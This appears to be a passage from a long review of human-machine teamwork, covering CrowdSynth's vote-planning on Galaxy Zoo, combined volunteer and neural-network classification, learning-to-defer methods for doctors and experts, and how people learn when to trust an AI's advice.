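After each vote, CrowdSynth can stop and give the most likely answer or request another vote. Volunteers are unpaid, but each vote takes time they could have spent on another galaxy. The system continues while the value of information is positive, meaning that the expected utility of continuing is higher than that of stopping now.

The usual shortcut of looking only one or a few votes ahead fails here because each vote is weak evidence. Kamar and colleagues found that for some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not change the model's answer. A planner that looks nine votes ahead at such a galaxy finds no benefit to justify collecting them, so it stops. Looking one reply ahead was enough in the telephone example, but for a galaxy it may take dozens of votes to get useful information.

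A planner also cannot check every possible sequence of votes. With six possible answers, ten votes can arrive in about 60 million sequences, and some galaxies in the data had as many as 95 votes.

### Two estimates from simulated futures

Kamar and colleagues instead simulated a random sample of complete futures, 2,000 at each decision. The simulator draws a next vote from the vote model, adds it to the evidence, and repeats until no more votes are available. It then draws a true answer from the answer model's probabilities at that point, when they rest on the most evidence. Within one simulated future nothing is uncertain any more, so it is easy to work out what stopping after any number of votes would have earned:

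value of stopping after k votes = reward for the answer at that point − k × cost of a vote.

Lower-bound sampling averages this value over all the futures for each k, then picks the best k. It is pessimistic because it commits to the same number of votes whatever those votes are. Upper-bound sampling picks the best k separately in each future and then averages the values. It is optimistic because it uses the coming votes and the true answer to choose when to stop, though neither would be known at that point.

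Suppose two futures are equally likely, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and each vote costs 0.01. In the first future, the current answer is right and stays right. In the second, it is wrong and becomes right only at the tenth vote.

| Plan | First future | Second future | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop now | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Buy one vote | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.490 |
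| Buy nine votes | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.410 |
| Buy ten votes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Buy one vote in the first future and ten in the second | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |

Stopping now is worth 0.5. Continuing is worth at least 0.9, from buying ten votes in both futures, and at most 0.945. Both methods therefore buy a vote, while a method that looks ahead nine votes or fewer would stop.

The methods can also disagree. If a vote costs 0.06, buying ten in both futures is worth only 0.4. The best fixed plan is to buy one vote, which is worth 0.44, less than the 0.5 from stopping, so lower-bound sampling stops. Upper-bound sampling gets 0.94 in the first future and 0.4 in the second, an average of 0.67, so it continues. The right choice depends on whether the early votes differ between the two futures, which neither method accounts for. The system can earn 0.67 if the first vote shows which future this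 is, but it should stop if the votes look the same until the tenth.

If the models are right and the sample is large enough, lower-bound sampling never collects a vote that isn't worth having, and upper-bound sampling never stops too early. The system recalculates after every real vote, so a decision to continue commits it to only one more vote.

### The test on 1,000 galaxies

Kamar and colleagues replayed 44,350 real votes on 1,000 galaxies. A correct answer earned $1, and they varied the cost of a vote from 0.01 cents to 10 cents.

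When votes were cheap, upper-bound sampling did best. It reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, or about 10 per galaxy. With 47%, or about 21 per galaxy, it was as accurate as collecting every vote. Lower-bound sampling stopped collecting votes too soon. In a separate test that spread a fixed number of votes over the 1,000 galaxies, both methods beat random allocation.

When votes were expensive, none of the planning methods did better than collecting no votes and relying on the image features. Figures from *Light at the End of the Tunnel* (Kamar and Horvitz, 2013) help explain this. The answer model for the same project was right 88% of the time with no votes, and 97.7% of the time on 1,000 test galaxies with all the votes. With a reward of $1, the full set of about 44 votes is therefore worth roughly 10 cents per galaxy, so at 10 cents a vote, a single vote costs about as much as the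 full set could add. Noise also made the model's predictions less reliable after a few votes than after none.

The test counted the volunteers' own consensus as the correct answer, so it could not have shown the system to be more accurate than the volunteers. Collecting all the votes and applying the 80% rule would have scored 100% by definition. CrowdSynth did not get a perfect score even when it collected every vote, because its answer model did not know the rule. Experts agree with the consensus in more than 90% of cases, but the consensus could still be wrong in a larger share of cases than the few percentage points that separate the better policies.

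The planner reduced the effort needed from volunteers. When the penalty for each vote was small, it scored higher, after subtracting those penalties, than asking either no volunteers or all of them. But the test does not show how much of the saving came from the machine's analysis of the galaxy images. A system that ignored the images and stopped when the volunteers clearly agreed would also have saved many votes.

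### A tree of possible votes

Kamar and Horvitz closed the gap between the two bounds by arranging the simulated futures in a tree. Futures that begin with the same votes share a branch and split where their votes differ. The algorithm works back from the ends of the tree, and at each branching point it compares stopping with continuing, averaged over all the futures that pass through that point. Each decision therefore depends only on votes the system will have seen by then. In the example with votes at 0.06, the estimated value of continuing is 0.67 if the first vote separates the two futures. If it does not, the plan is to stop. With enough samples and accurate models, the estimate converges on the exact answer.

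In Kamar and Horvitz's test on 1,000 galaxies, looking one vote ahead gave the same results as asking nobody, since no single vote could change the initial answer. The tree method earned more than lookaheads of 11 and 16 votes and more than two standard sampling planners. When each vote cost 0.01 cents, it matched the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 54% of them. Upper-bound sampling had used 47% a year earlier, but they didn't compare the two methods directly.

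Galaxy Zoo's second version asked a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. For example, only a volunteer who said that a galaxy was smooth was asked how round it was. The full tree has nine questions and 159 possible sequences of answers. Kamar and Horvitz (2015), in *Planning for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Tasks*, extended the planner to decide both whether to ask another volunteer and how far down the tree to take that person. One of their algorithms values a volunteer's answers to all the relevant questions together. The other values each question separately, so it can stop partway down. Kamar and Horvitz reported significant savings in effort. They also found that the image features clearly improved predictions of the final answers, even when the system already had the volunteers' votes.

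All these planners need a large archive of past votes for training. Other researchers also found the archive useful, and a later study used Galaxy Zoo data to train a classifier jointly with the policy for consulting people.

### Averaging volunteers and a neural network

Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, was developing similar ideas. According to Zooniverse's *I, for one, welcome our new machine collaborators* (2012), Edwin Simpson and colleagues had built a model that combined many classifiers, measured how well each performed and identified which to rely on. The platform had started work on a system to determine when it was worth asking people for help.

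The simplest combination came in a search for exploding stars. Volunteers on the Supernova Hunters project looked at changes between telescope images and judged whether each was real or an artefact. At least seven volunteers saw each image. In *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications*, Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017) averaged the share of volunteers who said "real" with a neural network's score, and counted a detection as real if the average was above a threshold.

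The table shows how many real detections each method missed among 10,908 expert-labelled objects, at three false-alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | Volunteers | Network | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |

Here the combination clearly achieves complementarity. At a false alarm rate of 10%, averaging the volunteers' and the network's scores halves the share of real detections missed. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking). Wright and colleagues identify a likely reason, which is that the network had trained mostly on faint objects and often misjudged bright ones, while volunteers were at their best on bright ones. A learned combination of the two scores did no better than the plain average, with results typically within one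 percentage point.

The table probably understates the network's performance. Volunteers saw only candidates that had already passed the network's cut-off, so the comparison leaves out all the artefacts the network had correctly rejected. The table does show that volunteers help a lot in sorting the candidates that pass. They can also find supernovae that the network would reject. For one week, Wright and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.436 to 0.3, and the volunteers unanimously identified a supernova that the network had scored at 0.39.

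Volunteers alone are not always more accurate than a machine. A Galaxy Zoo blog post about an earlier supernova project compared volunteers with a machine-learning classifier on 345 confirmed supernovae from 2010. The classifier missed fewer supernovae than the volunteers did at every rate of false alarms.

### Dividing the galaxies

Merging still requires several people to look at every image the machine sends them. Wright and colleagues expected the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope to produce about a million alerts a night. They estimated that even if a tenth of Zooniverse's million registered users took part, volunteers could supply only about a hundredth of the votes needed. For surveys of that size, the machine has to classify some cases by itself.

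In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) simulated such a system with the original votes from Galaxy Zoo's second version. They considered only the first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc. Each vote raised or lowered the estimated probability that a galaxy had features, by an amount that depended on the volunteer's confusion matrix. A galaxy's classification was complete once this probability rose above 0.99 or fell below 0.004.

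Every simulated night, the system trained a machine classifier on the finished galaxies, using five measurements of each galaxy's shape, such as how concentrated its light is. After several nights the classifier's accuracy levelled off, and it could then finish any galaxy to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The rest stayed available to both the volunteers and the classifier.

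Unlike the CrowdSynth test, this simulation can separate the machine's contribution from the benefit of a better way of counting votes. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of all the original votes.

| Method | Votes per finished galaxy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of votes for every galaxy, all equal | 35 | about 95% |
| Weighted votes, stopping when confident | 10.2 | 95.7% |
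| Weighted votes plus the machine | 4.4 | 93.1% |

The combined system finished galaxies about eight times as fast for a given number of votes. Weighting the votes and stopping early made it about 3.4 times as fast without machine vision. Adding the machine made it about 2.3 times faster again but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The combined run finished 210,803 galaxies in 32 days of project time, and the machine finished nearly half of them. It finished more than 70,000 at once when it was first used, then slowed down. Volunteers handled most of the finished galaxies that had features.

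The combined system's real accuracy could be higher than 93.1%, because the simulation treated the volunteers' consensus as the truth. It counted as errors all 7,060 galaxies that the machine labelled as having features but most volunteers had called smooth. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that the majority did have features. Many were discs without spiral arms or strong bars, which volunteers may have seen as smooth. Measuring the real accuracy would require expert labels for a representative sample.

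### From value of information to simple rules

Live projects have often divided work more crudely than CrowdSynth's planner. In *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse*, Fortson, Wright and colleagues (2018) describe software called Caesar, which applies the research team's rules to votes as they arrive. One project used it to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Each photograph had previously needed five votes, but the new rule stopped at two if the first two volunteers agreed with the machine's prediction. This cut human effort by 43% with no loss of overall accuracy. If the remaining photographs still took five votes each, about 72% of all photographs must have stopped at two.

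A rule like this is easy to explain and needs no model of future votes. But it requires two votes even when the machine's confidence is very high, and it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or how many volunteers are available.

Volunteers also differ in skill, but CrowdSynth's planner did not choose between them. Gravity Spy, a project that sorts bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors, assigns images according to skill. As *Gravity Spy* (2023) explains, beginners get the images that the machine classifies with high confidence, and these leave the queue quickly. Experienced volunteers get the images that it classifies with low confidence or cannot identify. Votes on the easy images add little information because the machine can already classify them, but they give newcomers practice, and the project depends on some newcomers becoming experts.

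In *Citizen science frontiers* (2019), Trouille and colleagues discuss this tension between efficiency and the interests of volunteers. They agree that people and machines can produce better results together than either can alone, but warn that a system designed only for efficiency can make volunteers less engaged, exclude some of them, and reduce the chance of unexpected discoveries. CrowdSynth's planner did not account for these effects, because it used only a fixed cost for each vote and a fixed reward for each correct answer.

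Unexpected discoveries are especially hard to fit into a value-of-information calculation, which covers only the answers on its list. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) describes machines that "mop up" the easiest images so that people can concentrate on the harder ones. It also reports that Galaxy Zoo volunteers were the first to identify the green peas, a new class of small, compact galaxies. A machine that confidently assigned a strange object to a familiar class could remove it before anyone had looked. People can sometimes notice things that their instructions did not cover. Wright and colleagues mention a search for gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them) in which volunteers found a red lens even though every example they had been shown was blue.

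People can stay involved in discovery if the machine looks for unusual images instead of removing ordinary ones. In *Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful*, volunteers inspected about 200,000 images that an anomaly detector had processed. They were better than the machine at rejecting uninteresting oddities such as image artefacts. They tended to agree on images with common features and disagree on rarer or more complex ones. CrowdSynth would have learned to label many of the disputed images "undecidable" and stop showing them to volunteers, although they may be the ones most worth a second look in a search for rare objects.

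## Training a model for the cases people find hard (2016–2020)

In 2016 a neural network and a pathologist judged whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes shown on slides, and together they came much closer to perfect than either did alone. Wang, Khosla and colleagues describe the network, which won the Camelyon16 contest, in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016). They trained it on millions of small patches from 270 slides. For a new slide, it estimated how likely each patch was to contain a tumour, and a second classifier turned this map into one probability for the whole slide.

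| Judge of the 130 test slides | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Network alone | 0.925 |
| Pathologist alone | 0.966 |
| Both combined | 0.995 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that combining the network's predictions with the pathologist's cut the pathologist's error rate from 3.4% to 0.52%, a drop of about 85%. The error rate here is 1 minus the AUC, so it measures how often a pair of slides is ranked in the wrong order, not how often a diagnosis is wrong. The improvement is still large, and the familiar explanation is that the network's errors were not strongly correlated with the pathologist's.

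The result comes from a single pathologist, and the paper does not explain how the two sets of judgements were combined. The advantage over machines alone also shrank quickly. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists a Harvard and MIT system that scored 0.994 on the same test slides without a pathologist.

Wang and colleagues had trained their network to be as accurate as possible by itself. The designers of earlier systems such as CrowdSynth had done the same, training their models without considering what people were good at and then adding a policy for consulting them. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups asked whether people's strengths should influence the training too.

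### Why the most accurate model may not be the best partner

Suppose half of all cases are routine and half are unusual, and a person is right on 95% of the routine cases but only 60% of the unusual ones. Two models are available. A policy distinguishes the two kinds of case, sending routine ones to the person and unusual ones to whichever model is chosen.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the person |
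| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | – |
| Generalist model | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Specialist model | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |

The specialist performs worse alone than the generalist does, but it is a better partner for a person because its mistakes are on cases that it never has to answer. Ordinary training would select the generalist because it measures only how well a model performs alone.

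Choosing between the two kinds of case matters when a model has limited capacity, meaning it can represent only fairly simple patterns, or when there are too few examples to learn everything well. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model could learn both kinds as well as the evidence allows.

### Learning to defer

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer in return for a fixed penalty. The model then declines the cases it is least sure of, whoever has to deal with them next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss of the person who receives the case. Their method, learning to defer, minimises the sum over all training cases of

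(1 − s) × loss of the model + s × (loss of the person + γ),

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers, and γ is an optional charge for deferring. If the person's loss is the same on every case, this is just rejection learning with a different penalty. Otherwise the two methods can disagree. A model might be unsure about a rare, unpigmented kind of melanoma, for example, but a doctor might be even worse at spotting it. Rejection learning would pass such a case to the doctor, while learning to defer would keep it.

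Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using trained classifiers in place of human decision-makers. In one experiment, the simulated decision-maker was unreliable about younger defendants. Learning to defer sent it more of the older defendants and was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral. The best versions also beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the classifier. When the decision-maker was biased against a group, the model could defer less often on that group, making the whole system fairer.

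These decision-makers were also given information that no judge has, namely whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. Since the task was to predict reoffending, this gave away some of the answers. The experiments show that a model can learn where its partner is reliable, but they provide little evidence about how reliable real judges are.

### Triage and the effort it frees

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, left the predictive model alone and worked on dividing the cases. They also considered what to do with the human time that automation saves. Let g(x) be the machine's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error after k units of effort, such as the opinions of k doctors. The problem is to choose which cases to automate, and how much effort to spend on each of the others, so as to minimise

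sum of g(x) over automated cases + sum of f(x, k) over the rest,

without exceeding a total budget of human effort.

They simplified this by giving the same amount of human effort to every case that people handle. A case's triage score is then its expected human error minus its expected machine error, and the machine takes the cases with the highest scores. If it takes half of all cases, two doctors instead of one can review each remaining case without increasing the doctors' total workload.

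Raghu and colleagues divided photographs of the retina between doctors and an algorithm to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of images. Part of the gain came from having several doctors look at the images not assigned to the algorithm.

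Two small neural networks estimated the triage scores by predicting where doctors would disagree and where the algorithm would err. Using the true error rates instead gave much larger gains, so Raghu and colleagues suggest that predicting doctors' and the algorithm's errors better may now help more than slightly improving the diagnostic model. The scores also picked out 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no mistakes. That could justify automating the diagnosis of those images even if people consider a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's, though the algorithm could still make mistakes on images outside the test sample.

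### A loss whose minimiser defers correctly

Training a network directly on the number of mistakes a team makes is hard, because a small change in the network usually leaves that number unchanged, which doesn't show how to adjust the network to reduce it. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also gives the fewest possible mistakes.

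Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of classes. They gave an ordinary classifier one extra output, for "defer", and made all the outputs add up to 1. On a training case with true label y, the loss is

−log p(y) − [person was right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for giving the right label a high probability, and the second rewards it for deferring when the person was right.

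To see why this works, consider all cases that look the same to the network. Let ηᵢ be the share whose true label is i, and a the share that the person gets right. The average loss is

−Σ ηᵢ log pᵢ − a log p(defer).

A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to the weight on its logarithm. The weights add up to 1 + a, so the best outputs are pᵢ = ηᵢ/(1 + a) and p(defer) = a/(1 + a). "Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the most probable label. If three labels have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the person is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.44, and the network defers. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the first label gets 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.38, so the network answers.

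Training one model to predict the answer and another to predict whether the person will be right leads to the same rule in the ideal case. Mozannar and Sontag describe how this can fail in practice. Suppose a person handles one group of cases perfectly, and no straight line separates the two classes in that group. In a second, smaller group, a straight line does separate them. A linear model trained on all the cases fits neither group well, although it only needed to learn the smaller one because the person could handle the other.

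The consistent loss does not solve this problem by itself, because its first term still trains the network to predict the right label for every case, including those the person will handle. In simulations with linear models, it did no better than separate training. Mozannar and Sontag then dropped the first term for cases the person had got right. Accuracy rose to an average of 6.4 points above separate training, matching that of a model given in advance the group it should learn.

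Their loss did help on photographs of everyday objects. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate training, partly because it needed one network instead of two. In another test, they simulated an average person by drawing from real people's labels, and this person was right 95.2% of the time. The separately trained system reached 95.1%, no better than sending every image to the person, while the best version of the new method reached 96.3%.

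### A loss for the whole team

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, added the cost of asking. Horvitz and Kamar had both worked on CrowdSynth, and the new study returned to its galaxies. For each case with features x and true label y, a policy q(x) is 1 if the machine asks a person and 0 if not. Asking costs c and yields the person's answer h. The aim is to maximise the average of

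q(x) × [u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x)) × u(y, m(x)),

where m is the machine's prediction, with or without the human answer, and u is the utility of that prediction when the truth is y. In the simplest case, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary training considers only u(y, m(x)), as if nobody could ever be asked.

Wilder and colleagues compared "fixed" methods, which train the predictive model first and then build a policy around it, with "joint" methods, which train both together. They tested both methods on two kinds of system, one that directly learns when to ask a person and one that calculates the value of information.

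In the direct family, joint training lets q take any value between 0 and 1. The obvious loss would average the loss with a person and the loss without one, but this often made training unstable. Wilder and colleagues instead blended the two predictions and measured the loss of the blend:

loss(y, q(x) × h + (1 − q(x)) × m(x)) + c × q(x).

Here h assigns probability 1 to the person's answer. The formula also allows a model that revises this answer, but accepting it unchanged worked better, so in this family, asking a person means deferring to them.

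With the blend, the model can be less accurate on cases that people will handle. The table assumes that the person is right and that the loss is −log of the blended probability of the true label. It omits the cost of asking, which does not depend on the model's prediction.

| Weight on the person, q | Loss if the model gives the truth 0.1 | Loss if it gives the truth 0.9 | Gain from the better model |
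| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.09 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The same improvement in the model lowers the loss almost 19 times as much when the system relies mainly on the machine, so training will devote a model's limited capacity to those cases. If the person is wrong, the true label gets only the model's share of the blend, and the improvement lowers the loss by 2.2 whatever the value of q. Training with this loss therefore also strongly favors improving the model on cases that people get wrong.

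Once the system is in use, it must either ask or not ask. It asks if

(1 − q(x)) × (the model's highest probability) < q(x).

When this holds, the person's answer will have the highest probability in the blend, whatever that answer is. A model whose best answer has a probability of 1 queries the person only if q is above 0.5. If that probability is 0.5, the threshold for q falls to a third.

### Making value of information trainable

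The other family uses three probabilistic models. One predicts the true label from the features, another predicts what the person would say, and a third predicts the true label from the features and the person's answer together. In the fixed version, Wilder and colleagues trained each model separately and then calibrated it. The system calculates the value of information by averaging over the answers the person might give, and consults the person when that value is positive.

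Suppose the machine thinks a slide has a 70% chance of being healthy, and a right answer is worth 1. Answering now is worth 0.7. If a pathologist is right 90% of the time on both healthy and cancerous slides, asking and accepting the pathologist's answer is worth 0.9 minus the cost of asking, so the machine should ask if that cost is less than 0.2. Asking a pathologist who is right only 60% of the time would not help even if it were free, because "healthy" would remain the best answer whatever the pathologist said.

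This calculation is hard to train through, because picking the best answer is an abrupt choice. A slight change in the probabilities usually makes no difference to the choice and occasionally reverses it. For joint training, Wilder and colleagues replaced each abrupt choice with a smooth one:

1. They replaced the utility of the best answer with a weighted average over all answers, in which an answer with expected utility u gets a weight proportional to eᵘ.
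2. They did this both for answering now and for answering after each possible human reply, and averaged the latter over the predicted replies.
3. They turned the two results into a soft decision, q = e^(utility if asked) / (e^(utility if asked) + e^(utility if not asked)).
4. They blended the predictions with and without the human answer according to q, added c × q, and adjusted all three models to reduce the loss.

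Every so often they recalibrated the models, since training for the team could otherwise make the stated probabilities unreliable.

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the soft decision q can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, so the model can never entirely ignore a case during training. Unlike the direct family, this family can overrule the person after asking, which makes it a form of merging.

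### Results on galaxies and lymph nodes

For the galaxies, Wilder and colleagues used 10,000 training images and 4,000 test images from Galaxy Zoo. They treated one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct answer. For the lymph nodes, they used 127 Camelyon16 slides that a panel of pathologists had read under realistic time pressure. The human answer was the reading of a randomly chosen panel member, and the correct answer came from a pathologist with unlimited time.

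Total loss is the error plus the cost of asking people. The table shows how much lower it was with joint training than with fixed training for the value-of-information systems. Each row covers query costs from 0 to 0.2, and a minus sign means joint training did worse.

| Task and size of the models | Smallest gain | Average gain | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxies, one layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
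| Galaxies, two layers of 50 units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Galaxies, two layers of 100 units | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Slides, one layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Slides, two layers of 20 units | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Slides, two layers of 50 units | 0.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues summarise the gains on the galaxy task as 21–73% for models with one layer and 10–15% for models with two, but their detailed figures for two layers average only about 9%. The larger gains are for the simpler one-layer model, and a designer who could train a better model would have little reason to use it.

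Joint training changed which mistakes the model made. For one class of galaxy, the jointly trained model performed worse than the fixed model when it acted alone, but better when it could query a volunteer. It queried volunteers less often about the most common class, which was easy for it to classify, and more often about classes that were hard for it.

On the slides, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of cases, which Wilder and colleagues identified using two features of the image. The fixed model was wrong on 29% of this group, and the joint model was wrong on none. In exchange, the joint model did worse on another group, where the pathologists were almost always right. The overall loss fell by 2%.

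The method was meant to produce this behaviour, but the numbers are small. A tenth of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement from 29% to zero would be about four slides. The example also comes from the largest model used on the slides, whose average gain was close to zero and whose maximum gain was about 2%.

### How far the gains extend

Wilder and colleagues conclude that training for the team matters most when a model has limited capacity. The table supports this, and so do the direct methods on the slides, where joint training cut the loss by up to 15% with 20 units per layer and made no difference with 50. But the direct methods on galaxies show the opposite pattern, gaining 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two.

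Theory also suggests that joint training helps less when models are richer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows that, for any class of models, there is a task and a person for which training a classifier first and a deferral rule second gives accuracy at least 1/d lower than training them together, where d measures how complex the classifier can be. The possible loss shrinks as the classifier becomes much richer than the deferral rule. However, this result assumes perfect knowledge of the task. With few training examples, even a large model may learn some parts of the task at the expense of others.

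Weighting errors unequally can restore some of the gain. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the average benefit for the largest model on the slides rose from 0.03% to 1.7%.

All the differences on galaxies were statistically significant, as were those for the direct methods on slides. Several of the value-of-information comparisons on slides were not significant. Even some of the largest differences met only a threshold of p < 0.15, rather than the usual 0.05.

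The human answers also came from logs, so nobody worked with the system. The pathologists had read an ordinary mix of slides, and one who received only the slides that a machine had passed on might read them more carefully or tire sooner. A specialised model also depends on the people it works with staying the same. If the pathologists who handled the slides it neglects left, it would be a worse substitute for them than an ordinary model.

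In all these methods, the machine decides whether to consult a person. Tuning a model for someone who sees its advice and makes the final decision is a separate problem, because that person may not follow the advice.

### Choosing among several experts

Later researchers extended deferral to groups of human experts. The ideal rule sends each case to the expert most likely to be right, or lets the model answer if it is more likely to be right than any of them. The natural way to learn this rule is to give the network a "defer" output for each expert and add a matching term to Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

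Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that this can make the system less accurate as experts join. The best output for label i becomes

pᵢ = ηᵢ / (1 + a₁ + a₂ + … ),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the experts' chances of being right. If the two likeliest labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, one expert who is right 80% of the time leaves a gap of 0.28 between their outputs. Ten such experts leave a gap of less than 0.06, and the network has much more trouble learning which label is right. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues added simulated experts who each knew five different breeds of dog. The group as a whole knew more with every addition, but the classifier got worse and dragged the system's accuracy down.

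Liu and colleagues solve this by using only one expert for each training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who got that case right. The sum in the denominator then no longer grows with every new expert. They prove that the new loss is still consistent, and it improved accuracy with both simulated and real experts.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to defer to several experts without training a deferral model. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

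### When human labels are scarce

Most of these methods need every expert to answer every training case, which is a lot of work. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a training algorithm that asks at most one expert about each case. The algorithm keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the evidence, picks an expert at random, and is more likely to ask if those rules disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the estimates unbiased. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries, and the savings grew with the number of experts.

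*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a handful of past decisions from each expert to predict how that expert would label many other cases. A deferral model trained on these predicted labels performed almost as well as one trained on the experts' actual labels, even with experts it had not seen before. But the experts were simulated, and each was always right about certain classes. Real people's strengths are less clear-cut, and learning them would presumably take more than a handful of decisions.

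### When people get tired

A person's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A model trained on their average accuracy would defer to them too little early in the morning and too much later.

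Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, treat fatigue as a result of the system's own decisions. Each case sent to a person adds to their workload, and their accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls as they tire. Sending them an easy case now can therefore make them more likely to get a hard one wrong later. The system plans over a whole session to save human effort for when it will help most, within limits on how many cases people handle. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets, whatever share of cases the machine kept. However, the fatigue was simulated, and a tired person in the simulation was as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one.

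Mou and colleagues' model learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular pattern of fatigue, and tracks whether recent answers were right. They tested it on the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled photographs, and then on those people's actual answers in their original order. On the actual answers, it beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the model's lead by less than half a point, but feedback mattered more when someone's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

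For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist based on a study of fatigue over the working week. They exaggerated the changes due to fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains on this task are probably larger than they would be in a hospital.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method for learning which experts to rely on while the system is running, even as experts come and go and their skill changes. The system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it sends to that person, so if it stops consulting a tired radiologist, it will not detect when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to people to check their accuracy, which sometimes means giving a case to the person who seems less likely to get it right.

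## When a person makes the final decision (2019–2023)

VoiceDialer's transfer policy and CrowdSynth computed when to use a person and what to do with the answer. In medicine, lending and the courts, people often make advised decisions instead, choosing whether to follow a machine's recommendation. Even a very accurate machine can fail to help them if they can't tell which recommendations to follow.

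### Learning where a machine goes wrong

To use a machine's advice well, people need some idea of when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), including Horvitz, studied how people form this idea in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. In their online game, objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI named Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

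The game randomly selected which kinds of object were defective, so players had no relevant expertise. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Players saw the result of each choice, and on average they improved. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on small circles, one player learned to override Marvin on the red ones but kept accepting wrong recommendations about the blue ones. The player made several more mistakes before working out that colour didn't matter.

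Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to fall as the number of visible features rose. Random errors were a bigger problem. Players learned to make the best choice when Marvin was wrong about 85% of one kind of object and never wrong about the rest, but when it was also wrong about 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

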